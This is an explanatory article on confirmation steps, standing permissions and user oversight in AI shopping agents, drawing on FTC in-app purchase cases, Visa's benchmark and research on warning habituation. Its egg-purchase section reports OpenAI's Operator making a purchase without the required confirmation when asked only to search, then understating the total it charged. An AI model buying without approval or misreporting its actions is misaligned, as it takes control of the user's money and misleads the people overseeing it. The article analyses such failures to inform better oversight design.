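# Consent, Confirmation Steps and User Oversight in Automated Purchasing

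## What does a person agree to when software buys for them?

Automated purchasing is buying in which software carries out some or all of the steps the buyer would otherwise do by hand. Some forms are old, such as subscriptions that renew every month and printers that order their own ink. Since about 2025, people have also been able to let software choose what to buy. A shopping agent is software that finds, selects and pays for goods on a person's behalf, usually after a request in ordinary language, and by late 2026 most of the large AI companies offer one in some form. The consultancy Bain & Company estimates that agents still carry out only about 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*.

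Developers of a shopping agent have to decide where to put confirmation steps, the points at which the software stops until the person approves or refuses a specific action. These steps can go in places other than the familiar "buy" button.

### A week's groceries

Suppose a shopper in the United States asks Muse, Meta's personal agent, to buy the week's groceries at Walmart for under $120. The thirty items are milk, eggs, bread and the ingredients for three dinners. Walmart opened its shop to Muse in late November 2026 in an invitation-only trial. *Walmart* (2026), published by etailment, describes the trial step by step.

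The first and easiest time for an agent to ask questions is when the shopper makes the request, because there is nothing to undo yet. It can ask whether "milk" means whole milk, or whether it may swap brands when something is out of stock. But the shopper doesn't yet know which of these questions will matter. Few people could list their grocery preferences in advance, because they discover a preference only when, for example, the wrong yoghurt arrives.

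Muse then searches for products, mostly out of the shopper's sight. It passes the shopping list to Walmart, which sends back matching products. Walmart has not said how it ranks products for an agent, how many it returns, or whether sellers pay for placement, according to Search Engine Journal's *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. The same article reports a test in which nine AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped six identical shelves, each with an obviously fake bargain (a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviewers, at a quarter of the usual price or less). The models bought the fake 65% of the time when it stood first and 34% of the time when it stood anywhere else. The test included neither Muse nor human shoppers, so it shows that position affects what software buys, but not whether it affects people less. An agent could stop at this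 stage and show the shopper every product the store returned. It could also name the shops it did not reach, such as Amazon, which has blocked Muse since September, according to Digiday's *Walmart is letting Meta's Muse shop its shelves*.

Most of the questions an agent could ask the shopper come up when it chooses the items, one for each line of the list. According to Digiday, Walmart can remove some of the guesswork by telling Muse which brand of milk the customer usually buys, without handing over the whole purchase history. Still, agents often get this stage wrong. Visa gave shopping tasks to 22 AI models from twelve developers, and Realtid reports that they failed in about 43% of attempts. In more than half of those failures, the agent bought something that did not meet the user's requirements, so more than one attempt in five ended in a wrong purchase. That is worse for the shopper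 than an agent that gives up, because the money has been spent.

When the first item goes into the basket, Walmart has the shopper set up a separate profile for the agent, with a spending limit. Some mistakes become visible only when the basket is full, such as six cartons of milk where one would do, or a total of $190. Checkout raises other questions about the delivery address, the time slot and the seller's terms, and payment raises the question of whether to charge this sum to this card now. Muse pays inside the conversation with a card the shopper has already saved at Walmart. It cannot add or change a card, and it never receives the unencrypted number.

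Returns let a shopper refuse a purchase after it has been made. Walmart applies its ordinary returns procedure even when an agent has done something the customer did not expect, according to UA.News' *Walmart launches Agent Gateway for shopping via AI agents*. Returns work well for durable goods such as a kettle, less well for perishable goods such as lettuce, and not at all for mistakes that nobody notices. The agent could also ask the shopper questions at this stage, such as whether they would rather have a refund or a replacement.

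Asking the person about each of the thirty items and each of the other six stages would mean 36 questions a week, or nearly 1,900 a year, compared with 52 a year if the software asked only once before each payment. Few people would put up with that many questions, so companies that want the person's approval tend to gather everything into one screen just before payment, where a single tap has to cover all the items and stages.

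### Four things in one click

On an ordinary website, clicking "buy" does four separate jobs. People rarely notice because one person does them all at once. When an agent does part of the work, the jobs can be split between the person and the agent, or happen at different times.

Authentication means proving who you are. A fingerprint, for example, shows that the phone's owner is present. An agent adds a second identity to check. In *When AI Clicks "Pay"*, Earp-Thomas (2026), writing as a lawyer for businesses that handle agent payments, advises them to verify both that the agent is genuine and that it acts for a particular person or company. The tools for this are new. For example, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI asks shops to recognise Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots.

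Authorising a payment is a different act. It permits a transfer of money, up to some amount, to some seller. One authorisation can cover many payments that somebody else will start. Walmart compares its arrangement for agents to adding an authorised user to a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. A parent who gives a teenager a card has authorised payments in this sense without knowing what the teenager will buy.

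A purchase also involves a contract, the agreement with the seller to buy certain goods on certain terms. The contract is usually made at the same time as the payment, but not always. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*, OpenAI warns users of its payment tool that approving a payment does not necessarily mean an order exists, and tells them to check the retailer's confirmation. Earp-Thomas leaves open whether a person has agreed to the terms when an agent ticks "I agree" on a site the person has never visited. Rather than rely on the tick, Earp-Thomas advises, merchants should make sure that a human accepts the terms or that the user has expressly authorised the agent to accept them.

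Last, the buyer wants this particular item. Checks on identity and payment do not confirm this. The fingerprint can be genuine, the payment within its limit and the contract valid, and the shopper can still end up with a crate of oat milk they didn't want. An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the person asked for or would have allowed. Walmart's rules for agents forbid this in roughly those terms. But enforcing such a rule requires knowing what the shopper would have allowed, and the request contains only a small part of that.

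Earp-Thomas expects disputes to arise in exactly this gap. An agent misreads a preference and buys a dearer product. The customer calls the charge unauthorised, while the bank and the merchant see a valid purchase by an agent that the customer appointed. Each side is right about a different one of the four jobs. (Who then bears the loss depends on the law and on the companies' terms.)

### Approval of every purchase

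In the most cautious arrangement, the agent may search and fill a basket on its own, but a person must approve each purchase before any money moves. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes it as the first wallet that both hides the card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, and only in conversations with "dots", its personal agents.

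The user adds a card once, then approves each purchase. In the OpenAI demonstration described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now buy things for you with your credit card*, the user asks for something, the agent searches and reports back, and a payment screen appears once the user decides to buy. According to Tyagi's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex*, that screen shows the merchant, the items, the total, the selected card and any shipping or recurring-payment terms. The user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. Only then does the payment network issue a token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the user's real card. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. The card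 issuer or the merchant can still refuse the transaction.

For the week's groceries, this would mean one compulsory confirmation covering thirty items. The fingerprint confirms the shopper's identity and authorizes the payment. The approval reflects what the shopper wants only if they have read the list, which no security check can establish. The recurring-payment terms deserve more attention than the rest, since one approval of a subscription presumably covers charges that arrive months later.

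How much this arrangement protects people therefore depends partly on how they behave, and researchers have several terms for how it can fall short. The catch rate is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops when asked to approve them. If ten of a hundred baskets contain a mistake and the shopper sends back four of the ten, the catch rate is 40%, regardless of how many good baskets the shopper also rejects. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers more approval requests. Part of it may be habituation, a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence. For example, a shopper who sees the payment screen for the fortieth time may approve the purchase before reading the total.

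The other two terms concern the person's attitude to the agent more than to the screen. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A shopper who barely glances at the basket may therefore be behaving sensibly if the agent almost never errs and the worst outcome is the wrong bread. Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. A shopper shows automation bias by buying the carton the agent labels "cheapest" when the price of a cheaper one is in plain view, even if it is their first purchase through the agent.

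### Standing permission within limits

A standing permission is approval given once, in advance, for any purchase that meets stated conditions, such as a price limit. The software then checks each purchase against those conditions. Three products from late 2026 offer this, and they differ in what the person specifies.

With Amazon's auto-buy, the user picks an item and sets a target price or a minimum discount. When the price falls far enough, Amazon's assistant places the order and, in the United States, charges the saved card, according to *AI शॉपिंग एजेंट्स की एंट्री*, a survey of these services in the Indian newspaper Jagran. The instruction stays active for six months. The assistant has little room to choose the wrong product because the user has already chosen it, but the user may no longer want it when the price drops. Someone who set a target price for a tent in June may have bought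 another tent by August, and the order will still go through if the price falls enough in November.

On 21 October 2026, Walmart introduced Agent Profiles in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*. Each agent gets its own profile within the customer's account, and its orders appear separately from the customer's own. By default, the customer approves every purchase. The customer can instead set a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, within which the agent can check out without asking. Walmart can still require an extra approval, and it always requires human approval when an agent shops outside the Gateway, Walmart's channel for approved agents. The customer can delete the profile at any time.

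The Walmart customer sets a spending limit and lets the agent choose the goods. With a $100 limit, the agent could fill most of a grocery basket with things the shopper dislikes. If the limit applies to each order rather than to a running total, four weekly orders could come to $400. Digiday describes it as an amount the agent may spend up to without seeking approval each time, which could mean either.

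Google's Gemini has a task feature that falls between approval and permission, depending on the settings. The user states what they need and their conditions, and Gemini searches, fills the cart and completes the checkout. In the United States, it pays with a Visa or Mastercard saved in Google Pay. According to Jagran, the user can set a spending limit and choose to have Gemini ask for approval before payment. One user may therefore approve every purchase while another approves none. In India, Gemini and Amazon's assistant can fill the cart, but the user has to make the payment manually.

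OpenAI also intends to let users eventually pre-approve purchases by spending limit, category or time period, though the November launch included none of these options. Visa's tools for OpenAI's agents, which the two companies announced in June, are meant to let users restrict merchants too, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The earlier users give approval, the more everyone depends on a trustworthy record of what they allowed. Several payment schemes rely on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised an agent to buy or pay.

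### Full delegation

Under full delegation, the person gives the agent a goal and a means of payment, and the agent decides what to buy and when. Earp-Thomas describes agents of this kind as growing rapidly, and notes that payment law assumes a human decision at the time of the transaction, which these agents remove. Fully delegated products for ordinary consumers are harder to find. PayBox, a wallet that the payments company MoonPay announced in July 2026, comes close. Fortune (2026) reported that users connect it to Claude or ChatGPT, and the agent can then book flights and restaurants or shop on Amazon. MoonPay's engineers present it as what was missing for people whose agents could look up prices but not buy. If the user fills such a wallet in advance, the balance limits the possible loss, so even this delegation has one condition.

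Visa expects people to give up approving each purchase gradually. At first, most agent purchases will involve a notification that the consumer has to approve, the Visa executive Forestell told Fortune. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes a scenario in which, after a thousand such approvals, the agent asks, "Do you want me to just not check?" That question would also be a confirmation step, and far more consequential than the others, because a yes covers every later purchase. The person would base their answer on a long run of purchases that seemed fine, some of which they may have approved without reading.

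## What does a confirmation step protect against, and what does it cost?

Before telling an agent to stop asking for confirmation, a shopper would want to know how many bad purchases the checks have prevented and how much time they take. A check prevents a bad purchase only if the shopper can tell from the screen that something is wrong, and many failures look normal on the screen.

### What a yes-or-no prompt can reveal

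A purchase can go wrong in at least six ways. A confirmation prompt that shows the product, the shop and the total, with buttons to approve or refuse, helps with some of these much more than with others.

| Failure | Example | Does the prompt reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The shopper wants a price comparison and the agent tries to buy | Yes, because a request to buy is itself a surprise |
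| Wrong item | The television cannot play the family's old videos | Only if the screen shows that detail and the shopper knows to look for it |
| Unrequested extra | A tip, a rush fee or a membership | Usually, if the screen lists it separately from the total |
| Manipulated agent | A seller steers the agent towards a worse offer | Rarely, because the screen leaves out the offers the agent passed over |
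| Another person using the account | A child buys game currency on a parent's tablet | Only if the prompt reaches the parent and the child cannot answer it |
| The buyer's own impulse | A late-night order the buyer regrets by morning | No, although the pause may give the buyer time to reconsider |

Agents can be manipulated, as Microsoft found when it ran several through a simulated marketplace, according to PaymentsJournal.

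Wrong items are the hardest to judge, partly because the agent often writes the prompt. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how well merchants' websites serve agents, points out that when an agent decides to buy, its own record is the only record of the terms the site displayed. If the agent has misread the return policy, a prompt it writes will repeat the mistake. The shopper can notice that they don't want what the agent describes, but can't tell that the shop is selling something else unless they open the shop's page.

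Sometimes the merchant hasn't published the information. The same benchmark rates whether a merchant's site makes clear the full price, the cancellation or return terms, the delivery date and the exact product variant. If one of these is unclear, an accurate prompt would have to list it as unknown, and a plain yes-or-no prompt has no obvious place for that.

Impulse buying is different because the agent may have done nothing wrong. Visa surveyed 2,000 US consumers in early 2026, and nearly 40% said an AI agent or tool had led them to buy something they would not otherwise have considered, according to The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*. Some of those purchases were presumably good ones. A confirmation prompt can't separate them from purchases the buyer will later regret, because the buyer wants both at the moment of approval.

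### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler describes what happened in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator needed to log in to grocery delivery services to search them, and Fowler gave it access without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

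Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. Fowler then walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, the credit card app on his phone reported a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, more than twice the Mercato price. Delivery cost another $7.99, service fees $4, priority handling $3, the tip $3 and the bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards and gave the total as $19.68.

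OpenAI designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was investigating why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun to introduce stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations.

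A prompt would almost certainly have stopped this purchase. Fowler had asked for a search, so any request to buy would have alerted him, whatever price it showed. But if he had wanted the eggs and been willing to pay up to $25, he would have approved a prompt that showed Operator's figure of $19.68, and still paid $31.43.

Operator made a similar mistake in another of Fowler's tests. Asked to find a cheaper internet plan, it reported one for $13 a month, but the provider's site listed the plan at $13 less than the current $68. Fowler noticed the missing minus sign by looking at the browser window. When he then asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the correct total and also found that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. If Operator had only asked him to approve the plan, he might well have missed these problems.

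OpenAI's reply also suggests a design weakness, because the agent appears to have partly controlled whether the user was asked to confirm. If the same software decides what to buy and when to ask, one error can cause both a bad purchase and a missing prompt. ChatGPT Wallet avoids some of this risk because the payment network issues the substitute card number only after the user has passed a security check, so an agent that fails to ask has no number to pay with. That protection doesn't cover a card saved in a shop's own account, which is what Operator used.

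### How often agents choose badly

Fowler's eggs are one case, and Operator is now an old product. Visa tested 22 much newer models for its Agentic Commerce Benchmark, published in November 2026. Each model tried 15 shopping tasks three times, for a total of 990 runs. The tasks included choosing a television, a laptop and a personal care appliance.

The models had to talk to a customer who did not volunteer all of their requirements. In one task, the customer wants a television and mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but says nothing about the budget. The customer also needs certain gaming features and support for a particular video format for family recordings. To pass, the model had to uncover all the requirements and then buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable, so a lucky guess counted as a failure.

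The models failed 42.8% of runs. The best model passed 82.2% of its runs and the worst 28.9%. In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Realtid and NDTV Profit both reported that these purchases did not match what the customer had asked for, but Visa's description also includes purchases made before the model had uncovered all the requirements. Some of those products may have been suitable by luck, so at most about 23% of runs ended in a wrong purchase.

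A confirmation step might not catch many of these errors. The customer in the television task could refuse a set that cost too much, since the price would be on the screen. Noticing a missing video format would be harder, because the customer would have to remember the requirement and check the product details for it. Customers who could do that reliably would have less need for an agent that asks good questions.

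Earlier questions may help more than a confirmation step. A model that hasn't found out the budget can stay within it only by chance. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs on average, against 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. This doesn't prove that asking more questions would improve a given model, because more capable models may be better at both asking and choosing. Uncovering the requirements was also part of the passing standard, so some connection was inevitable.

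Visa also found that models often failed tasks they had already passed. A model passed all three attempts at a task only 34.2% of the time. So a shopper whose agent chose well last month has some reason to trust it, but less than they might think, even for the same kind of purchase.

The benchmark stops before checkout and payment, which Visa plans to add later. It therefore doesn't cover the fees and missing confirmation that made the egg purchase so annoying. It also provides little evidence about simple orders for a named product. Visa also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells services meant to make purchases by agents more trustworthy.

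### Passwords that opened a period of unlimited buying

Long before shopping agents existed, app stores had to decide how often to ask before charging a customer. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon over games in which children could spend real money on virtual goods. All three companies used a prompt for at least part of the period the cases covered, but a parent who approved one could be authorizing much more than they knew.

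In the simplest case, when a parent typed a password to allow one purchase inside a game, Apple kept the password active for 15 minutes, so the child could keep buying without another prompt. According to the FTC, Apple did not tell parents about this window, and often showed a password prompt without explaining that entering the password would complete a purchase. Charges generally ran from 99 cents to $99.99 each. One parent reported that a daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called Tap Pet Hotel. At the top price, that takes about 26 purchases, which would fit easily into 15 minutes.

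According to the FTC's (2014) complaint, Google required no password when it began offering in-app purchases in 2011, so children could spend money by tapping pop-up boxes during a game. In 2012, Google added a password box, but the box gave no information about the charge, and entering the password allowed unlimited purchases for 30 minutes. Google's employees had names for the resulting refund requests, including "family fraud".

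Amazon changed its system several times. It too required no password at first, in November 2011, and within weeks its employees were calling the situation a "near house on fire" in internal messages, according to the FTC (2014). In March 2012, it began to require a password for any single charge above $20. A child could still make fifty purchases of $19.99, nearly $1,000 in total, without being asked for one. From early 2013, Amazon asked for a password in more situations, but after one entry, further purchases often needed no password for between 15 minutes and an hour. The company had no system for obtaining informed consent until June 2014, and then only on its newer devices.

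These windows were standing permissions that parents did not know they had given. According to eWeek's *Apple to Pay $32.5M for Kids' In-App Shopping Sprees*, FTC chairwoman Edith Ramirez and commissioner Julie Brill said they objected to Apple continuing to hide its 15-minute window after tens of thousands of customers had complained, not to the window itself. A parent who knows about the window might take the tablet back after the first purchase.

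Apple settled in January 2014 and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. Google settled that September for at least $19 million. Both agreed to obtain express, informed consent before charging for anything inside an app, and to let customers withdraw consent to future charges. One FTC commissioner, Joshua Wright, voted against the Apple settlement because the billing practices had affected a "miniscule percentage" of Apple's customers, according to Ad Law Access' *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds* (2014). Wright's objection is serious for anyone designing prompts, since a prompt shown to everyone takes everyone's time, even if only a few families need it. It is weaker against disclosure, which needs only an extra sentence on a screen the parent already has to use.

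Amazon fought the case and lost in April 2016. In passages of the ruling that the FTC published, the court rejected Amazon's argument that nobody had suffered harm because it gave generous refunds. The court reasoned that many customers probably never knew they had bought anything, and that the time others spent seeking refunds was also a harm. Refunds for an agent's mistakes have the same limits, since a customer may never notice a $3 priority fee.

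Amazon had to give refunds, but the court refused the injunction that the FTC wanted. In November 2016 it also rejected the FTC's request for a $26.5 million lump sum, and ordered Amazon to notify customers and reimburse those who made a claim, according to Fortune's *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents' Permission* (2016). Amazon had offered gift cards, but the judge insisted on a different form of payment because Amazon would recover some of the profit when customers spent the cards. When the refunds began in May 2017, the FTC (2017) said that more than $70 million in charges from November 2011 to May 2016 might qualify.

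According to *Judge* (2016), by late 2016 all three companies required a password for in-app purchases unless the customer deliberately chose to buy without one. Parents who disliked the prompts could still turn them off.

### Time, interruptions and abandoned purchases

Prompts take time even when nothing is wrong. If each answer takes ten seconds, one question per weekly grocery order takes the shopper about nine minutes a year, and asking at every item and stage adds up to more than five hours. A shopper who spends two minutes properly checking the thirty items in each order, instead of just tapping to approve, will need about an hour and three-quarters a year, even with only one prompt each time.

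Being interrupted can burden the user more than answering the question does. Operator stopped about 30 seconds into the search for a cheaper internet plan because it needed Fowler's login. Fowler described the constant pauses for information as one of Operator's biggest limitations. An agent that waits for an answer also can't finish while its owner is asleep or in a meeting, and someone else may take the delivery slot in the meantime.

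Card payments involve a similar trade-off, because banks interrupt some online purchases to check who is paying. Many do so through 3-D Secure, which lets the bank that issued the card assess a payment during checkout. The bank may approve the payment using background information about the device and the order, or ask the buyer to enter a code or approve the payment in the banking app. European rules on strong customer authentication require at least two kinds of proof for many electronic payments, such as possession of a phone and a fingerprint.

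Some honest buyers give up at this point, perhaps because the code doesn't arrive or the phone is in another room. Whether the check is worthwhile for a shop depends on how many of them leave and how much fraud it prevents. Suppose a shop with 1,000 orders earns €10 on each honest order and loses €50 on each fraudulent one. If an extra check stops three frauds, the shop saves €150. It comes out ahead if fewer than 15 honest buyers abandon their orders because of the check.

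Buyers' gains and losses may be quite different from the shop's. A buyer who gives up on an impulse purchase may be better off, though one who gives up on a birthday present has lost something. Fraud victims also lose hours to phone calls with the bank, and the shop's accounts don't include that time. A fall in the shop's sales is therefore a poor measure of the total loss the check causes to everyone involved.

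Fraud figures only partly show how useful a confirmation step is, because they mainly measure payments made by the wrong person. If an agent buys the wrong television with its owner's approval, the purchase doesn't count as card fraud. Apple's password prompt could correctly identify the parent and still allow a child to spend for the next 15 minutes.

An identity check can also show the buyer what they are paying for. Visa reports that European banks have completed live purchases by agents using payment passkeys, login credentials that can replace a password. If the bank interrupts the buyer anyway, showing the items and the full price on the same screen adds only the time needed to read them.

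### Who gains when buying becomes easier?

One-click checkout removes the confirmation step. The shop stores the customer's card and address, so a single press completes the order. This can increase spending because customers may complete purchases they wanted but would have abandoned out of irritation, or make purchases they would have dropped with a few more seconds to think. Both effects raise sales, so a shop's revenue alone can't establish whether its customers are better off.

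The in-app cases are unusually informative on this point because many of the account holders later complained. Fortune estimated the unauthorised charges on Amazon at $86 million. All the estimates in the case are uncertain, and the judge considered even the $26.5 million request too high because it might have included failed password attempts that had nothing to do with children. The cases show that removing a prompt can lead to a lot of spending that the account holder never wanted. But the buyers were children, some of them too young to read, so the cases don't measure how adults respond to one-click checkout.

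Amazon kept 30% of every in-app charge, and Google kept about the same share, according to the FTC. The companies that designed the prompts therefore earned money from purchases that parents didn't notice. When Amazon set its threshold at $20, one employee said customers would be more upset about an unprotected $99 purchase than about a $20 one. A threshold chosen for that reason might reduce complaints more than it reduces unwanted spending.

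Companies that provide shopping agents may soon have a similar incentive. Eight in ten merchants expect to pay commissions on sales that agents bring them, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*. A provider paid this way loses its commission whenever a user taps "no". It also has reason to prevent bad purchases that users would notice, since they may abandon an agent that wastes their money, but it has less reason to prevent the ones they would miss.

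Other companies prefer to keep some friction. NDTV Profit reports that Gap and Coach let agents browse their catalogues but not complete purchases. Retailers more generally worry about fraud and whether the customer has really approved an order. Amazon blocks several outside agents but has suggested that it could work with them on suitable commercial terms. A retailer that insists on its own checkout may be protecting its customers, its advertising income or both.

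Visa says that consumers will need reliable experience of purchases with a human involved before they move to full autonomy, although payment networks earn money when people buy and Visa might be expected to favor fewer prompts. Its survey gives it a commercial reason for this position. The Paypers reports that only 38% of respondents were comfortable with AI completing a purchase autonomously, and 60% would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. PYMNTS found that only 6% of consumers were willing to let an agent make a purchase on its own.

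### Does asking every time defeat the point of delegating?

Critics of frequent prompts argue that people use an agent to avoid work, and that repeated questions give that work back to them. This is fair for some purchases. Someone who wants concert tickets as soon as they go on sale at four in the morning gains little from an agent that waits hours for approval.

But for many purchases, most of the work is searching. Comparing eggs across several delivery sites might take a person ten minutes, while refusing a $31 order takes a few seconds. In Visa's survey, 58% of respondents were comfortable with AI comparing prices, far more than were comfortable with it completing the purchase. Many people seem to want help with the search but want to make the purchase decision themselves, and for them a question before payment is part of the service.

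The value of a confirmation question is roughly the chance of a wrong purchase, times the chance that the shopper catches it, times the loss that refusing would prevent. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in four wrong, and each mistake costs $20 to put right. If the shopper catches 40% of the mistakes, each question saves $2 on average. Reading the question for 30 seconds costs 20 cents if the shopper's time is worth $24 an hour, so asking is worthwhile.

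Now suppose the agent reorders the same dishwasher tablets every month, gets it wrong once in 200 orders, and each mistake costs $5. With the same catch rate, a question saves an average of one cent but costs 20 cents. The critics are right in this case, and a standing permission with a sensible limit would serve the shopper better. The numbers are invented, but the two cases would still differ even if the numbers changed quite a lot.

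Amazon made a version of the critics' argument in court, saying that customers prefer a seamless experience. The court accepted for the sake of argument that they do, but found that this was "not incompatible" with asking for consent. It suggested that a clear explanation and a request for authorisation at the start could be more seamless than Amazon's unpredictable password prompts. One well-explained request can replace many poor ones if the person understands how much they are agreeing to.

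Both calculations above also assume that the shopper catches 40% of mistakes no matter how often the agent asks for confirmation. If shoppers pay less attention as prompts accumulate, each extra prompt protects them less than the one before and may make important prompts easier to miss.

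## Why do people stop reading prompts?

Shoppers can stop reading payment screens even if they think the agent is unreliable, because habituation is a response to the prompt itself. It sets in when a screen appears repeatedly and looks the same each time, and nothing bad follows.

Psychologists use memory to explain why people stop reading prompts. When a person first sees something, the brain forms a model of it and unconsciously compares what the person sees later with that model. If they match, the person pays less attention. If the person doesn't see it for a while, the memory weakens and some attention returns. Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers were studying how people click past warnings long before shopping agents existed.

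### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from the Chrome and Firefox browsers to see what people did when they met more than 25 million security warnings. Some warned of malware (sites that may install harmful software) and some of phishing (sites that imitate others to steal passwords). Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not verify that a site was the one it appeared to be. In every case the user could turn back or continue. These are the shares of warnings that people clicked through:

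| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded malware and phishing warnings, although many security experts at the time believed that users ignored nearly every warning. Users were right to heed these two kinds of warning, because they were almost never false alarms. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, since a legitimate but badly configured site can trigger one.

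Chrome users clicked through certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users, partly because Firefox normally saved a user's decision to accept a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave users no way to continue to some important sites, such as PayPal, which could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between the browsers. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the repetition also made Chrome users less attentive.

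The timings support that suspicion. Of the people who continued past a certificate warning in Chrome, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, which is long enough to read about six words. People who turned back took longer, with 47% leaving within 3.5 seconds. The most common error, an issuer the browser didn't trust, made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. They clicked through warnings about expired certificates, which were much rarer, 57.4% of the time, and took about a second longer to do so.

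Clicking quickly through the most common error is consistent with habituation but doesn't prove it. Akhawe and Felt counted warnings and did not follow individual users over time, so they could not observe whether anyone's attention fell. Users may also have learned that this error was usually harmless, in which case clicking quickly was reasonable.

### Attention over five days and three weeks

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) studied how attention changes over time in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*. They scanned the brains of 15 young adults at the same time each day for five days, while an eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. Each day the participants saw 260 images, including 20 security warnings that appeared four times each and never changed. They had to rate how serious each warning was, which gave them a reason to look at it.

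Activity in brain regions that process vision fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes also rested on fewer points per viewing, with an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. The researchers mixed in new images every day, which let them separate the effect of repetition from tiredness.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. Each repeat of a warning within a day reduced the number of eye fixations by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 between the first showing and the fourth. A night without warnings restored about 0.37, roughly half the loss, so people started most days a little less attentive than the day before. The brain scans showed significant recovery on the second, third and fourth days but not on the fifth. The eye-tracking data also suggested that recovery shrinks as the week goes on, although the scans did not confirm this.

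A week in a scanner is very different from a week of shopping, and someone who orders groceries every Saturday has six days to forget the payment screen. The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment under more normal conditions. For three weeks, 102 students used their own Android phones to download and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a screen listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, including permission to charge purchases to their credit card. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions, and they knew they could lose course credit if they broke the rule too often.

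Students who always saw the same screen design refused 87% of the risky apps at first, but only 55% after three weeks. They had seen about five screens a day, or roughly 70 in total. A shopper with one approval a week would take well over a year to see that many.

The students still cared about the risks. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the risky permissions at about 6 out of 7, compared with 2 for the safe ones. A second group saw screens whose appearance kept changing, and its refusals fell only from 87% to 76%. Both groups faced the same risks and the same effort to refuse, so weighing the risks against the effort can't easily explain why they behaved differently.

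It could explain some of the decline within each group, though. Students needed three apps a day, so every refusal meant finding another one, and nothing bad happened to those who accepted. Some were probably just tired of the chore.

Showing prompts more often doesn't always change people's answers. Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, gave US volunteers a browser extension that displayed cookie banners, the boxes that ask whether a website may track a visitor. For a week, half of them saw a banner at most once every 10 minutes and the other half at most once every 60 minutes. The two groups made much the same choices, possibly because people had already been dismissing cookie banners for years and another week made little difference. Also, someone who always accepts cookies can do so without reading the banner.

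Frequency matters more when people have to notice something. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and others showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the box more often reduced the share who noticed to about a third of its earlier level. This result is probably more relevant to purchases than Lin's, because a shopper checking a basket has to notice what is different this time.

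### Can skimming be rational?

Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that people who ignore security advice are often better off. Everyone who follows the advice spends time on it, but at most it prevents the harm to the few who would otherwise become victims.

If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. Herley made a similar calculation from PayPal's fraud losses, which came to about 13 cents per active user per year. That would pay for roughly one minute of a user's time at the US minimum wage.

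Certificate warnings were an extreme case. As far as Herley could determine, every certificate error that users met was a false alarm, so reading the warnings had no benefit. When fraud happened, banks covered most of the losses. US rules limited a customer's share of an unauthorised transfer to $50 if they reported it within two days of discovering it. Shoppers who have approved an agent's mistake may find it harder to call the payment unauthorised, so they may have more reason to read confirmation prompts.

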